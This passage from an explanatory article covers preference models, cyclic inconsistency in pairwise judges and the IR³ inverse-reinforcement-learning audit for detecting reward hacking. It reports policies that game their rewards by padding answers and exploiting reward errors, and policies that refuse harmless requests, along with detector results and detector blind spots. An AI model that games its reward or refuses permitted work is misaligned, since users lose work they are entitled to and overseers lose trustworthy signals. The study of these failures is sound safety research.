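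Pooling comparisons into scores can also reduce noise. Formenti and colleagues give a simple case in which a set of scores fits the true preferences exactly and annotators label every pair equally often. One estimator learns each pair separately, and the other averages each response's results, as in the score calculation above. The upper bound on the worst error is larger for the separate estimates, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of responses. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a factor of about 1.7 for eight responses and 6 for a hundred. Formenti and colleagues take this as a reason why preference models can be easier to hack. This argument is only suggestive, because a neural preference model also shares what it learns between pairs, and the advantage of pooling shrinks or disappears when real preferences are cyclic.

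The larger the cyclic part, the less the scores can be trusted. Jiang and colleagues call its size a "certificate of reliability", and distinguish cycles among three items from longer loops that contain no inconsistent triple. If most of the inconsistency is in triples, the order of closely ranked items may be unreliable while the order of distant ones is sound. In their example, diners disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. It would therefore be safe to set a cut-off between the two groups, but not between hot dogs and pizza.

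The check depends on which pairs the judge compares. With eight responses, comparing all 28 pairs leaves 21 independent ways for the margins to contradict the scores. Comparing seven of the responses only with the eighth leaves none, so scores always fit perfectly, however inconsistent the judge is. In NVIDIA's circle of 16 answers, the margins can contradict the scores only by failing to add up to zero around the circle. Developers who make fewer comparisons therefore have less evidence about whether a score makes sense.

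A large cyclic part isn't necessarily a mistake, since cycles may reflect real disagreement among people or one person weighing several criteria, as Jiang and colleagues point out. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats cycles in comparisons by paid online workers mainly as noise and outliers, and uses them to find unreliable answers. The evidence on language-model judges is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with a weaker judge, but also found that written reasoning made pairwise judges both more accurate and more cyclic.

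A judge can have a small cyclic part and still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but its scores only measure length. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency measures can't detect such a bias. A single table also can't show whether a judge's rankings are stable between runs, which they show is different from consistency within one run. When three language models ranked homeless households for housing support and emergency patients for treatment, Llama's choices were the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the process.

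### A preference model with a separate score

Huang and colleagues built the split into a preference model for language-model training. For each response, the network returns a score r and a short list of numbers v. It computes the margin between two responses as

r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic term from v(y) and v(y′)

The cyclic term changes sign when the responses swap places. The network processes each response once, as an ordinary reward model does, and then compares responses with arithmetic that takes little compute. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the best of several answers, the network beat a Bradley-Terry model by 1.7 points at 2 billion parameters (57.6% against 55.9%) and by 0.85 points at 8 billion.

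Their training method starts from the score part and gradually brings in the cyclic part. At iteration t, with the setting they used, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first iteration therefore gives the cyclic part no weight, and the third still gives the score part almost four times as much weight as the cyclic part. With the smaller preference model, the resulting policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained by SPPO on Bradley-Terry scores. The two policies differed in both preference model and training schedule, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the cyclic part.

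This is attractive for oversight because developers could train on the full margin and still log r for every response. But the split in the trained network is imperfect. The cyclic term contains no overall ranking only if the lists v average zero across responses, and in one model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51. A plot of r may therefore miss part of the ranking. An auditor could probably recover that part by averaging each response's full margin over a fixed sample of rivals, but the result would depend on the sample.

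### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Both approaches so far need access to the preference model, but inverse reinforcement learning needs only the policy's behaviour. It looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a policy that earns it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues place one such inverse method, IR³, among the audits that developers can run on a finished model.

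Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a policy with its own earlier version from before preference training. For each prompt, they sample one response from the trained policy and four from the earlier one. A separate network gives each response a score R and learns to pick out the trained policy's response, using the probability

exp(R of that response) / sum of exp(R) over all five

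If the trained policy's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network identifies the trained policy's response with probability 0.65. With enough data, R approaches the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the response's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO's implicit reward measures the same quantity, up to scale, but IR³ estimates it with a separate network that auditors can analyze, and it doesn't need access to either policy's probabilities.

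To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B policies on five known reward models and tried to recover each reward from the policy's responses. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards ranked a pair of responses in the same order 84 to 88% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, new policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49% of comparisons with the original policies.

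Beigi and colleagues next use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to break the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from separate features. They then take responses known to be hacks and look for features that contribute at least two standard deviations more to their scores than to those of ordinary responses. For policies that had learned to pad their answers, 22 features met this test, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats. The total contribution of such features serves as a hack detector. The table gives the detector's AUC in three settings, alongside those of the original reward and a simple rule suited to each setting, such as answer length.

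| Type of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting errors in a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Retraining with a penalty on the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. These are good results, but the comparison favours IR³, which was given labelled examples of the hacks it was meant to detect. A plain classifier trained on the same examples would have been a harder test.

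Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. Wang and colleagues compare the general problem to unknown security flaws, because detectors tuned to past exploits may miss new ones. The audit also happens after training, so the developer has already paid to train a policy that may be flawed.

The main weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, but only if the policy is exactly optimal for some reward under a KL penalty of known strength. Doubling both the rewards and the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the scale can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Features that change together are a more practical problem. If training made answers both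 longer and more accurate, a reward for length and a reward for accuracy may fit the sampled responses about equally well. The researchers reply that they don't need the original reward, only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour.

That reply is weaker for policies trained without a scalar reward, which the five tests did not include. In a cycle of three responses where each beats the next with probability 0.7, the equilibrium policy gives all three equal probability. If the earlier policy did too, training has changed nothing, and IR³ would give all three the same reward. An auditor would see no preference, although the preference model favours one response in every pair.
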